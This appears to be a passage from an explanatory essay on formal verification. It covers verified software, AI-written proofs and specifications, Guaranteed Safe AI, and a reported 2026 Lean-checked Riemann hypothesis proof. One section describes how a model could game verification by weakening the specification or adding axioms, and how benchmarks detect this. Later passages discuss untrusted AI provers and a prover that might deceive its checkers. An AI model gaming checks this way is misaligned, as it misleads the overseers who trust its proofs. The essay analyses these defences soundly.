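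The audit found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code. This is only modest evidence for the value of the proofs, because Lean's design prevents most memory errors in unverified code too. The testing was also better suited to finding crashes than wrong output.

Earlier studies found faults in similar places. CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that the compiled program behaves as the source code requires. In 2011 researchers tested it with Csmith, which generates random C programs. According to *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, they found bugs in its unverified front end but none in its verified optimisation passes. In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three verified distributed systems, which coordinate work across several computers. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave users wrong results. None was in the verified protocols. Most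 were where verified code interacted with unverified code, for instance to use the network or the disk, and a few were in the specifications and verification tools.

The developers of seL4, a small operating-system core, publish a list of what their proofs assume, including that the hardware behaves as described and that the startup code and some hand-written low-level code are correct. Their proof that programs can't leak information to each other doesn't cover leaks through timing. On some processors the proofs extend to the compiled code, so users don't have to trust the compiler. seL4 is about the best case for the view that people need only understand the mapping, since an engineer can read the list in a few minutes, but checking whether a particular machine satisfies it takes much longer. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into verified systems by exploiting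 the physical properties of hardware, as the Rowhammer attack does.

### AI that writes programs with proofs

People rarely wrote proofs about software because they took so much work, but AI is changing this quickly. When Bursuc and colleagues tested the models of 2025, at least one model succeeded on 82 per cent of the tasks in Dafny, 44 per cent in Verus (a verifier for the language Rust) and 27 per cent in Lean. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026), an agent working without expert help proved all 217 lemmas that researchers had selected from RustBelt, a project on the safety of Rust's standard libraries. By October 2026 several established benchmarks for formal reasoning were close to saturation, according to *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026). Benchmarks for verified programs were still small, because few people have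 the expertise to write the specifications.

The specification is often less reliable than the proof. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a random sample of successful programs and found that about 9 per cent of the specifications were too weak and another 15 per cent were poor translations from another language. So in nearly a quarter of the sample, the model had solved a different problem from the one intended.

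A model could also cheat by changing the specification or adding its own axioms. The system in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) compares the specification in the submitted program with the original, so the model can't weaken it unnoticed. *Vero* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build whole verified repositories, rejects proofs that use unapproved axioms. It also screens for code that behaves one way in the proof and another when it runs, the weakness behind Trail of Bits' short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem. These measures protect the specification people supplied, but they don't check whether it is a good one.

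### Proofs about AI itself

Dalrymple and colleagues want guarantees about what AI systems do in the world. Their proposal, Guaranteed Safe AI, has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right, or at least an upper limit on the probability that the AI violates it. For a self-driving car, the world model would include the weather and other road users, and the specification would include the rules of the road and their order of priority.

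Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who developed the software-testing tool Hypothesis, doubts that anyone can prove much about a neural network. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he points out that even a small language model has a few billion parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. Treating the parameters as exact real numbers would make the mathematics easier, but computers round them, so the conclusions would not apply to the model that runs.

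The proposal doesn't always need a proof about the parameters. In the discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Omohundro suggested that an untrusted AI could supply designs or control actions together with proofs, and a trusted system could check the proofs before using the designs or taking the actions. In a talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark described another approach, in which software works out what algorithm a neural network has learned and rewrites it in Python, and his team then proves it correct in Dafny. He gave what he called a toy example, a network that adds numbers. Hatfield-Dodds doesn't expect explicit software to outperform machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best.

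He also thinks that Guaranteed Safe AI only moves the problem, because someone now has to show that the world model matches the world. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that any approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit. They also want the guarantee to reflect how reliable the model is. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a system that someone has proved safe for *n* steps should be safe in reality with probability at least

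(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If ε is one in a million, this is 99.9 per cent for a thousand steps but only 37 per cent for a million. Estimating ε is the hard part, especially in situations unlike any people have observed.

Their boldest reply is that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This doesn't quite follow, because the AI only needs a model good enough to find one plan that works, and can correct mistakes along the way, while a safety proof has to cover everything the AI might do. The AI's model might also be in a form that nobody else can inspect.

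Dickson's main objection is that the most worrying harms are too complex to define and model. To prove that a piece of DNA is harmless to people, he argues, researchers would have to simulate years of its effects on a body with about 36 trillion cells. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single cell much simpler than a human one. Misinformation may be even harder to define, since a genuine photograph can mislead people when presented out of context.

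Omohundro replied that physicists already have a complete formal account of the laws behind everyday phenomena, and that engineers have reliable models based on them. Another participant objected that nobody could work out the details of how water freezes from those laws alone. In practice, people combine theory with experiments at each level, and this participant thought the gaps would make formal verification fail.

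A commenter on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* thought Dickson was attacking a stronger claim than his opponents had made. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make *certain* pathogens. A proof of this might need only a list of forbidden sequences, not a simulated human body. Such a proof seems much more achievable, but a far more capable AI might design a pathogen that wasn't on the list.

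Another reader gave the example of trying to prove that a program will never send a series of innocent-looking requests that happens to trigger an unknown bug in an old database server somewhere on the internet. The program's owner can specify what it should do for its users, but to specify that it harms nothing else, they would have to describe everything else it might affect. Omohundro proposes designing the other systems so that people can verify them too. He admits that the transition would be very difficult and "may involve great hardship and loss of life".

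Even with a perfect proof about a DNA synthesiser, the buyer would have to check that the machine they received matches the one described in the proof. It might have a faulty part or a secret back door, and taking it apart to check would require its full design. Someone using a chatbot over the internet can't inspect the computer it runs on at all. Dalrymple and colleagues propose hardware that erases its secret keys if it detects tampering. This would make it harder to alter a machine after it left the factory, but the buyer would still have to trust that the factory built it as designed.

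### If the AI writes the specification

A far more capable AI might write better specifications than people can. Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI systems to suggest specifications, criticise them and find cases where two specifications differ. People would then check the parts of a specification instead of writing it from scratch.

Automatic checks are a poor substitute for this. *Spec-Harness* (2026) gives the example of a function that swaps the case of a letter and leaves other characters alone. An AI-written specification for this function applies only when the input is a lowercase letter, and then requires only that the output be some capital letter. A function that turned "a" into "Q" would satisfy it. The verifier accepted the specification for the original function, as it would accept one with no requirements.

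An AI that sees the program before writing the specification may also copy the program's mistakes into it. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026), models wrote specifications for incorrect programs, but produced one that matched the written requirements for only about a quarter of the programs. Some of the faulty specifications passed verification along with the faulty program. More than half of these repeated the program's mistake (82 per cent for GPT-5.5), and the rest were too weak. It would be safer to have the AI write the specification before it sees the program.

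Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, tested AI-written specifications on examples of correct and incorrect output. The best model, from late 2025, succeeded on 28 per cent of 164 short programming problems. The low score partly reflects the limits of the AI verifier, because a specification passed only if an AI could prove that it accepted every correct example. The best verifier could confirm only 30 per cent of the specifications that human experts had written.

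Examples also help people check a specification without reading all of it. Suppose an AI has two candidate specifications for sorting and finds that only one allows [3, 1, 3] to become [1, 3]. Anyone can decide which they want. For the insulin pump, the AI might point out that a limit for each hour on the clock allows the full hourly dose at 12:59 and again at 1:00. A doctor could see the danger without knowing any logic.

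Comparing candidate specifications shows only where they differ. If they all ignore running time, the comparison won't reveal the omission. Other AI systems can search for harmful behaviour that the specification allows, but as with mathematical definitions, finding none is only weak evidence that none exists.

The amount of material people have to check also matters. The median specification in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* has 16 lines for textbook-style programs and 117 lines for tasks from real software. For an AI that acts in the world, people would also have to examine the world model and decide which harms to include and how much risk to accept.

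A more capable AI could shorten the list of assumptions by proving more of the links between the source code and the chip. The insulin pump's engineers might then no longer have to trust the compiler or the runtime, but they would still have to measure how much insulin the pump delivers.

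## The Riemann hypothesis proof of November 2026

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, posted a four-page note on his website announcing that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. He released 14 archives of Lean code instead of a paper. According to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), they contain 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. Reading them at one line a second, eight hours a day, would take about 600 days. The Lean and Mathlib communities announced one day later that they had full confidence in the proof, before anyone had read all the code.

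### What Alpöge claimed

The Riemann hypothesis limits how far the number of primes can differ from what mathematicians expect. Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026) gives the example of the first trillion whole numbers, where a standard formula predicts about 37.6 billion primes and is off by only 38,262. If the hypothesis is true, the error for numbers up to *x* never grows much faster than √*x*, even when *x* is too large for anyone to count the primes.

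Alpöge also claimed a generalised form of the hypothesis, about a family of functions called Dirichlet L-functions. A Dirichlet L-function takes the zeta function's sum, 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, and replaces the 1s on top of the fractions with a repeating pattern that respects multiplication. One of them is

1 − 1/3ˢ + 1/5ˢ − 1/7ˢ + …

This pattern omits the even numbers. An odd number gets a plus sign if it leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4, and a minus sign if it leaves remainder 3. The zeros of the resulting function control how evenly the primes split between those two remainders. The generalised hypothesis says that for every such pattern, all the function's zeros with real part between 0 and 1 have real part ½. A pattern of all 1s gives the zeta function, so the generalised hypothesis implies the original. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), the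 proof covers all Dirichlet L-functions but not the wider families that number theorists also study.

Alpöge was open about how much of the proof he didn't understand. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. Stepanov used a calculus technique that doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge says he replaced it with a chain of transformations called theta lifts, and that Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. He admitted that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his account of them, based on a machine-written summary, "might make zero sense". Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as presenting the argument "before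 having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics".

People had played a larger part in August, when Claude found a partial result about the zeros of the zeta function. According to Anthropic, Alpöge and his colleague Ralph Furman examined that work to understand it, while another member of staff formalised it with Claude. In November outsiders had little besides the Lean code to examine. They also had reason to be wary, because Anthropic's shares had started trading the day before. Alpöge called the timing "horrible" and said the cynical explanation was false, but people could check the proof without deciding whether to believe him.

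### Compiling the files and matching the statement

IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) reprints the communities' joint statement, which the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed. The communities applied four criteria that the Xena Project, a blog about formal mathematics, had published eight days before Alpöge's announcement. The formal statement had to be correct, the code had to compile, the code had to prove that statement, and the proof had to be valid. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, also published a detailed log of his own checks.

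Sutherland compiled all 175,187 files without an error. Dozens of other people also compiled the library and got the same export file, which contains the raw proof that checkers read. Everyone was therefore checking the same proof and could use each other's results. Compiling alone would be weak protection against a dishonest author, because it runs the author's code.

The next task was to confirm that the library proved the right theorem. Mathlib already had a definition of the Riemann hypothesis, the one whose behaviour at *s* = 1 had caused Loeffler and Stoll some trouble. Members of the community wrote a file that imported only Mathlib and stated the hypothesis using this definition. They compared this statement with Alpöge's theorem using comparator and a separate tool, con-leche, and both tools found an exact match. If Claude had replaced the zeta function with an easier one, the comparison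 would have failed.

The library has five main theorems, including some about the generalised hypothesis. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) reports that both tools matched all five to their intended statements. However, the communities' certificate covers only the classical hypothesis, so the generalised statements have had less public scrutiny. They also have their own pitfalls. For example, the pattern with 0 for even numbers and 1 for odd ones has the L-function (1 − 1/2ˢ)ζ(*s*), whose first factor has infinitely many zeros with real part 0. A statement that did not exclude these zeros would be false. Lean's acceptance of a proof is good evidence against that mistake. Mistakes that make a statement too weak, such as leaving out some of the patterns, are still worth looking for.

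Sutherland then listed the axioms the proof used and found only Lean's standard three, so the proof didn't assume the hypothesis or something equivalent as an extra axiom. Unlike the short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem, it also didn't rely on compiled code for its calculations.

### Running the checkers

Reports seem to differ on whether Lean's own kernel had finished checking the complete export by 22 November. According to unwire.hk, all the files passed when Sutherland replayed them through the kernel one module at a time. He was also running the kernel on the complete export, and *Гипотеза Римана* reports that this run was still going on 22 November. But on 21 November the communities had already included the official kernel among the checkers that had checked the export. Both accounts could be right, since many people had the same file and someone else may have finished first. The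 full run is useful because it doesn't depend on Lean's stored files, which an attacker could corrupt.

According to HeadTopics, the independent checker nanoda took 27 minutes 42 seconds and con-leche took 3 minutes 15 seconds. Con-leche's time works out at about 89,000 lines of the original code a second. Another independent checker, Lean4Lean, initially reached a limit on computing steps in five modules. Sutherland raised the limit, and all 175,187 modules passed.

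According to the joint statement, con-leche and a related checker, con-ron, also each come with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that the checker cannot accept a false proof. Nanoda has no such proof. In January researchers had not yet formalised a proof that Lean's logic is sound, and during the summer false proofs had got past both the official kernel and nanoda. A verified checker protects against flaws in the logic as well as programming mistakes, provided that set theory is consistent and that people can trust whatever checked the correctness proof, as well as the compiler and computer used to run the checker.

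Understanding AI, a newsletter, concluded that Alpöge's proof could be wrong only if all the verification programs had unnoticed bugs. This is roughly right about the steps of the proof, but a single misunderstanding shared by several programmers could produce all those bugs. The official kernel and nanoda had shared a bug in September, so Hindustan Times is too optimistic in calling a bug in one version of the kernel unlikely to appear in another. The two verified checkers protect better than several more unverified ones would have.

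They were especially useful here because most mathematicians already believed the Riemann hypothesis. A bogus proof would have agreed with their expectations, unlike the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, so they would have had less reason to look for a trick.

### Proving equivalent forms

Sutherland also tested whether the library could be used to prove other statements that are equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians know many of these, and some are much easier to read than the original. Jeffrey Lagarias published a good example in 2002. For a whole number *n*, let σ(*n*) be the sum of its divisors and let *H* = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*n*. The Riemann hypothesis is true exactly when, for every positive *n*,

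σ(*n*) ≤ *H* + *e*^*H* × ln *H*.

For *n* = 12, the divisors add up to 28, and the right-hand side is about 28.32. The statement doesn't mention complex numbers or the zeta function, so a reader doesn't have to consider how Lean handles ζ(1).

A formal proof that Mathlib's definition implies an inequality like this is strong evidence that the definition is not too weak. If the definition had accidentally been trivial, a proof of the inequality from it would prove the real Riemann hypothesis without the other 17 million lines. People have since also checked some of the theorem's specific consequences for the primes by computer, according to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*.

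### One day compared with years

On the day of the announcement, Hindustan Times expected the review to take weeks, but the communities certified the result in about a day. Other famous proofs have taken people far longer to check. Grigori Perelman wrote his papers on the Poincaré conjecture in 2002, and the Clay Mathematics Institute announced in March 2010 that it would give him the prize, according to Gazeta.ru's *Британский Перельман* (2018). Referees spent four years on Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture and still could not certify it.

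The most direct comparison is with a 900-page draft proof of the same theorem, which Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote for human readers without AI assistance. Ravi Vakil of Stanford announced it hours after Alpöge's. Computers needed minutes to check Alpöge's proof, which nobody could read. Understanding AI reports that Masullo had shared his work with other mathematicians months before the announcement, and that they were still working through it after Lean users had finished checking Alpöge's.

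This comparison leaves out the work of writing a formal proof. When Peter Scholze asked for a machine check of his theorem in 2020, nobody else knew the area well enough to confirm the argument, and the check took half a year, according to Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI*. Much of that work was translating his argument into Lean. Alpöge and Claude had done the equivalent work before anyone else saw the proof. Referees also judge whether a paper is original and well explained, which the Lean community didn't try to do.

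AI has also made the translation much faster. TechRadar's *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* reports that Claude took 11 days to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, a job people had expected to take years. If the same tools can handle Masullo's draft, mathematicians may be able to find out whether it is correct without waiting for referees.

The Riemann case is strong evidence against one version of the claim that checking gets harder as provers improve. An AI helped prove something that had defeated mathematicians for 167 years, and con-leche still checked the proof in about three minutes. The case is much weaker evidence about a prover that tries to deceive its checkers, because nobody has suggested that Claude was trying to. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose argument about exploitable judges is the best reason to worry about such a prover, was alarmed by the news and called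 the hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". But he was alarmed by the capabilities an AI would need to prove such a theorem, and that concern makes sense only if the proof is genuine.

### Mathematicians' reactions

James Maynard of Oxford told the New York Times that he was "98 or 99 percent certain" the result was right, according to Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem*. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that he was "super excited" about the solution. But he called AI's part in it "slightly unsatisfying" and pointed out that nobody yet fully understood the proof.

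The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* collects several harsher comments. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said that mathematics is really about the question "why?", which the proof doesn't answer at all. Andrew Granville of the Université de Montréal called the release "garbled" and thought Alpöge should have prepared a readable account first. Brian Conrad of Stanford thought it outrageous to release a proof without fully understanding it.

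Conrad's objection would be very serious for an ordinary paper, because a referee would be right to doubt a result whose author didn't understand the argument well enough to answer questions about it. With a formal proof, Alpöge's gaps in understanding don't weaken the evidence for the theorem. They do make the proof harder for others to learn from, though Terence Tao noted that there is at least a human author to consult.

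Alpöge also wrote in his note that he had tried to produce a readable version and "hit 250,000+ pages", a claim that no checker could test. Several news sites repeated the figure as the length of the proof. On 23 November, according to WIRED, he explained that it was a joke, and he later apologised for it. He added that the Lean code obviously contained a lot of junk but compiled.

### From 17 million lines to a readable argument

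Within days, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic had used Claude to remove most of the proof's unnecessary lines, and they released the shorter version on 25 November. Root.cz gives its length as 76,000 lines, a reduction of 99.6 per cent, and describes a second, more readable version of about 300,000 lines. HeadTopics' *Riemann hypothesis* gives 113,000 and 477,000 lines for the two versions, counting comments and blank lines. The shorter version proves the same five main theorems, and independent checkers accepted it.

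The original 17 million lines therefore reflected how Claude wrote the proof more than how complicated the mathematics is. Even so, 76,000 lines of Lean is far more than most mathematicians would want to read, and the argument draws on a lot of advanced theory. Tao's first impression was that it seemed to use the full power of modern work on the Langlands program and arithmetic geometry.

Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo ran the proof through Lean himself and has written an outline of the main argument in 15 steps. One central idea is a conflict between divisibility and size. A whole number divisible by 1,024 is either 0 or at least 1,024 in size. The proof constructs much more elaborate objects that are highly divisible in a similar sense, and puts a limit on their size. If the number of primes strayed too far from the expected number, these objects would be nonzero but too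 small for their divisibility, which is impossible. Balancing the two effects leads to the exponent ½.

This gives a curious reader some idea of why the theorem is true, but it is far from a full explanation. Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London told WIRED he thought mathematicians working together could reduce the proof to under 10,000 readable pages, and possibly under 1,000. By the start of December, two detailed versions in ordinary mathematical language already existed, one of 1,687 pages from a project called rh-lean-roadmap and one of 1,155 pages by Bartosz Naskręcki. Root.cz cautioned that AI did much of the work on both and that nobody had completed an independent human review.

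A reader who gets stuck in one of these versions can follow its links to the verified Lean proof and see what the step is supposed to be. The explanation might still depart from the Lean proof, as OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper did, but readers already know that a valid proof exists. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thinks understanding the proof could bring large benefits. In International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, he compares a correct and understood proof to a Rosetta Stone that would complete a partial dictionary between branches of mathematics.

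The case therefore gives a good deal of support to the people who want understanding. Almost everything Radziwiłł and Pasten hoped to get from a proof was missing on 21 November, even though the theorem was as well checked as any in mathematics. But the case doesn't support the stronger claim that people can't know the theorem is true until they understand the proof.

### The Clay Institute and the search for faults

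The Clay Mathematics Institute still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November. The institute considers awarding its million-dollar prize only after a solution has appeared in a qualifying publication, at least two more years have passed, and mathematicians generally accept the solution. Martin Bridson, the institute's president, called the announcement historic. He told the BBC that the rules date from "a pre-AI era", and the institute had not decided whether Alpöge could receive the prize, according to International Business Times.

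The two-year wait gives mathematicians time to find mistakes that the first referees missed. For a formal proof, the wait is useful mainly because people can find faults in the checkers and rerun the proof on repaired versions. By 1 December people had raised minor points about terminology and technical details, but Root.cz knew of no documented error that would refute the proof. Ten days is a short time, though, since some of the kernel faults found in the summer had been there for months. The shorter version also gives some reassurance, because a proof that depended on a checker's fault might well have stopped working when Sernau's team rewrote it, although a rewrite could preserve the trick by accident.

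### How often the statement will come first

Loeffler and Stoll published their account of the Riemann hypothesis's formal statement in Lean in July 2025, 16 months before Alpöge announced Claude's proof. Number theorists had time to look for mistakes in the statement and could test it against well-known equivalent forms. Neither Alpöge nor Claude could adjust its wording to suit the proof. This makes the proof about as good a case as one could design for the view that a simple checker and a well-understood statement are enough.

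Other famous conjectures can have most of these advantages if people write and inspect the formal statements now, but fame doesn't guarantee them. Yang–Mills theory is the subject of another Clay problem, but OpenAI's announcement about it led to an argument over which kind of "existence" its Lean code had established. CzechCrunch's *Geniální matematik to udělal znovu* reports that some of OpenAI's other Lean proofs were recently found to have a mismatched statement or a non-standard assumption.

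Nobody has counted how often a trusted statement exists before its proof, but this must be uncommon in everyday research, because most theorems are not old conjectures. Mathematicians usually settle on the exact statement, and often introduce new definitions, while they work on the proof.

A follow-up to the Riemann proof appeared within nine days, but it needs more checking than the original. On 29 November the company Axiom Math announced that it had extended the method to the Dedekind zeta functions of certain number systems. According to Root.cz, its formal proof uses three extra axioms, which are supposed to be theorems from the existing literature. An independent check confirmed that the code compiles and uses exactly those three. Someone still has to compare each axiom with the published theorem, because a small difference could make the result worthless.

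Formal libraries of similar length can require very different amounts of human checking, as Axiom Math's other recent project shows. Mehta's *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* describes how the company's AI agents translated the Stacks Project, a reference work on algebraic geometry, from 7,654 pages into about 16 million lines of Lean. That is nearly as long as Alpöge's original proof, and a kernel can check both. But people had to examine only one statement and its definitions to trust the proof of the classical Riemann hypothesis, and they had already done so. To trust the translated Stacks Project as a reference, they would have to compare thousands of definitions and theorems with the originals.
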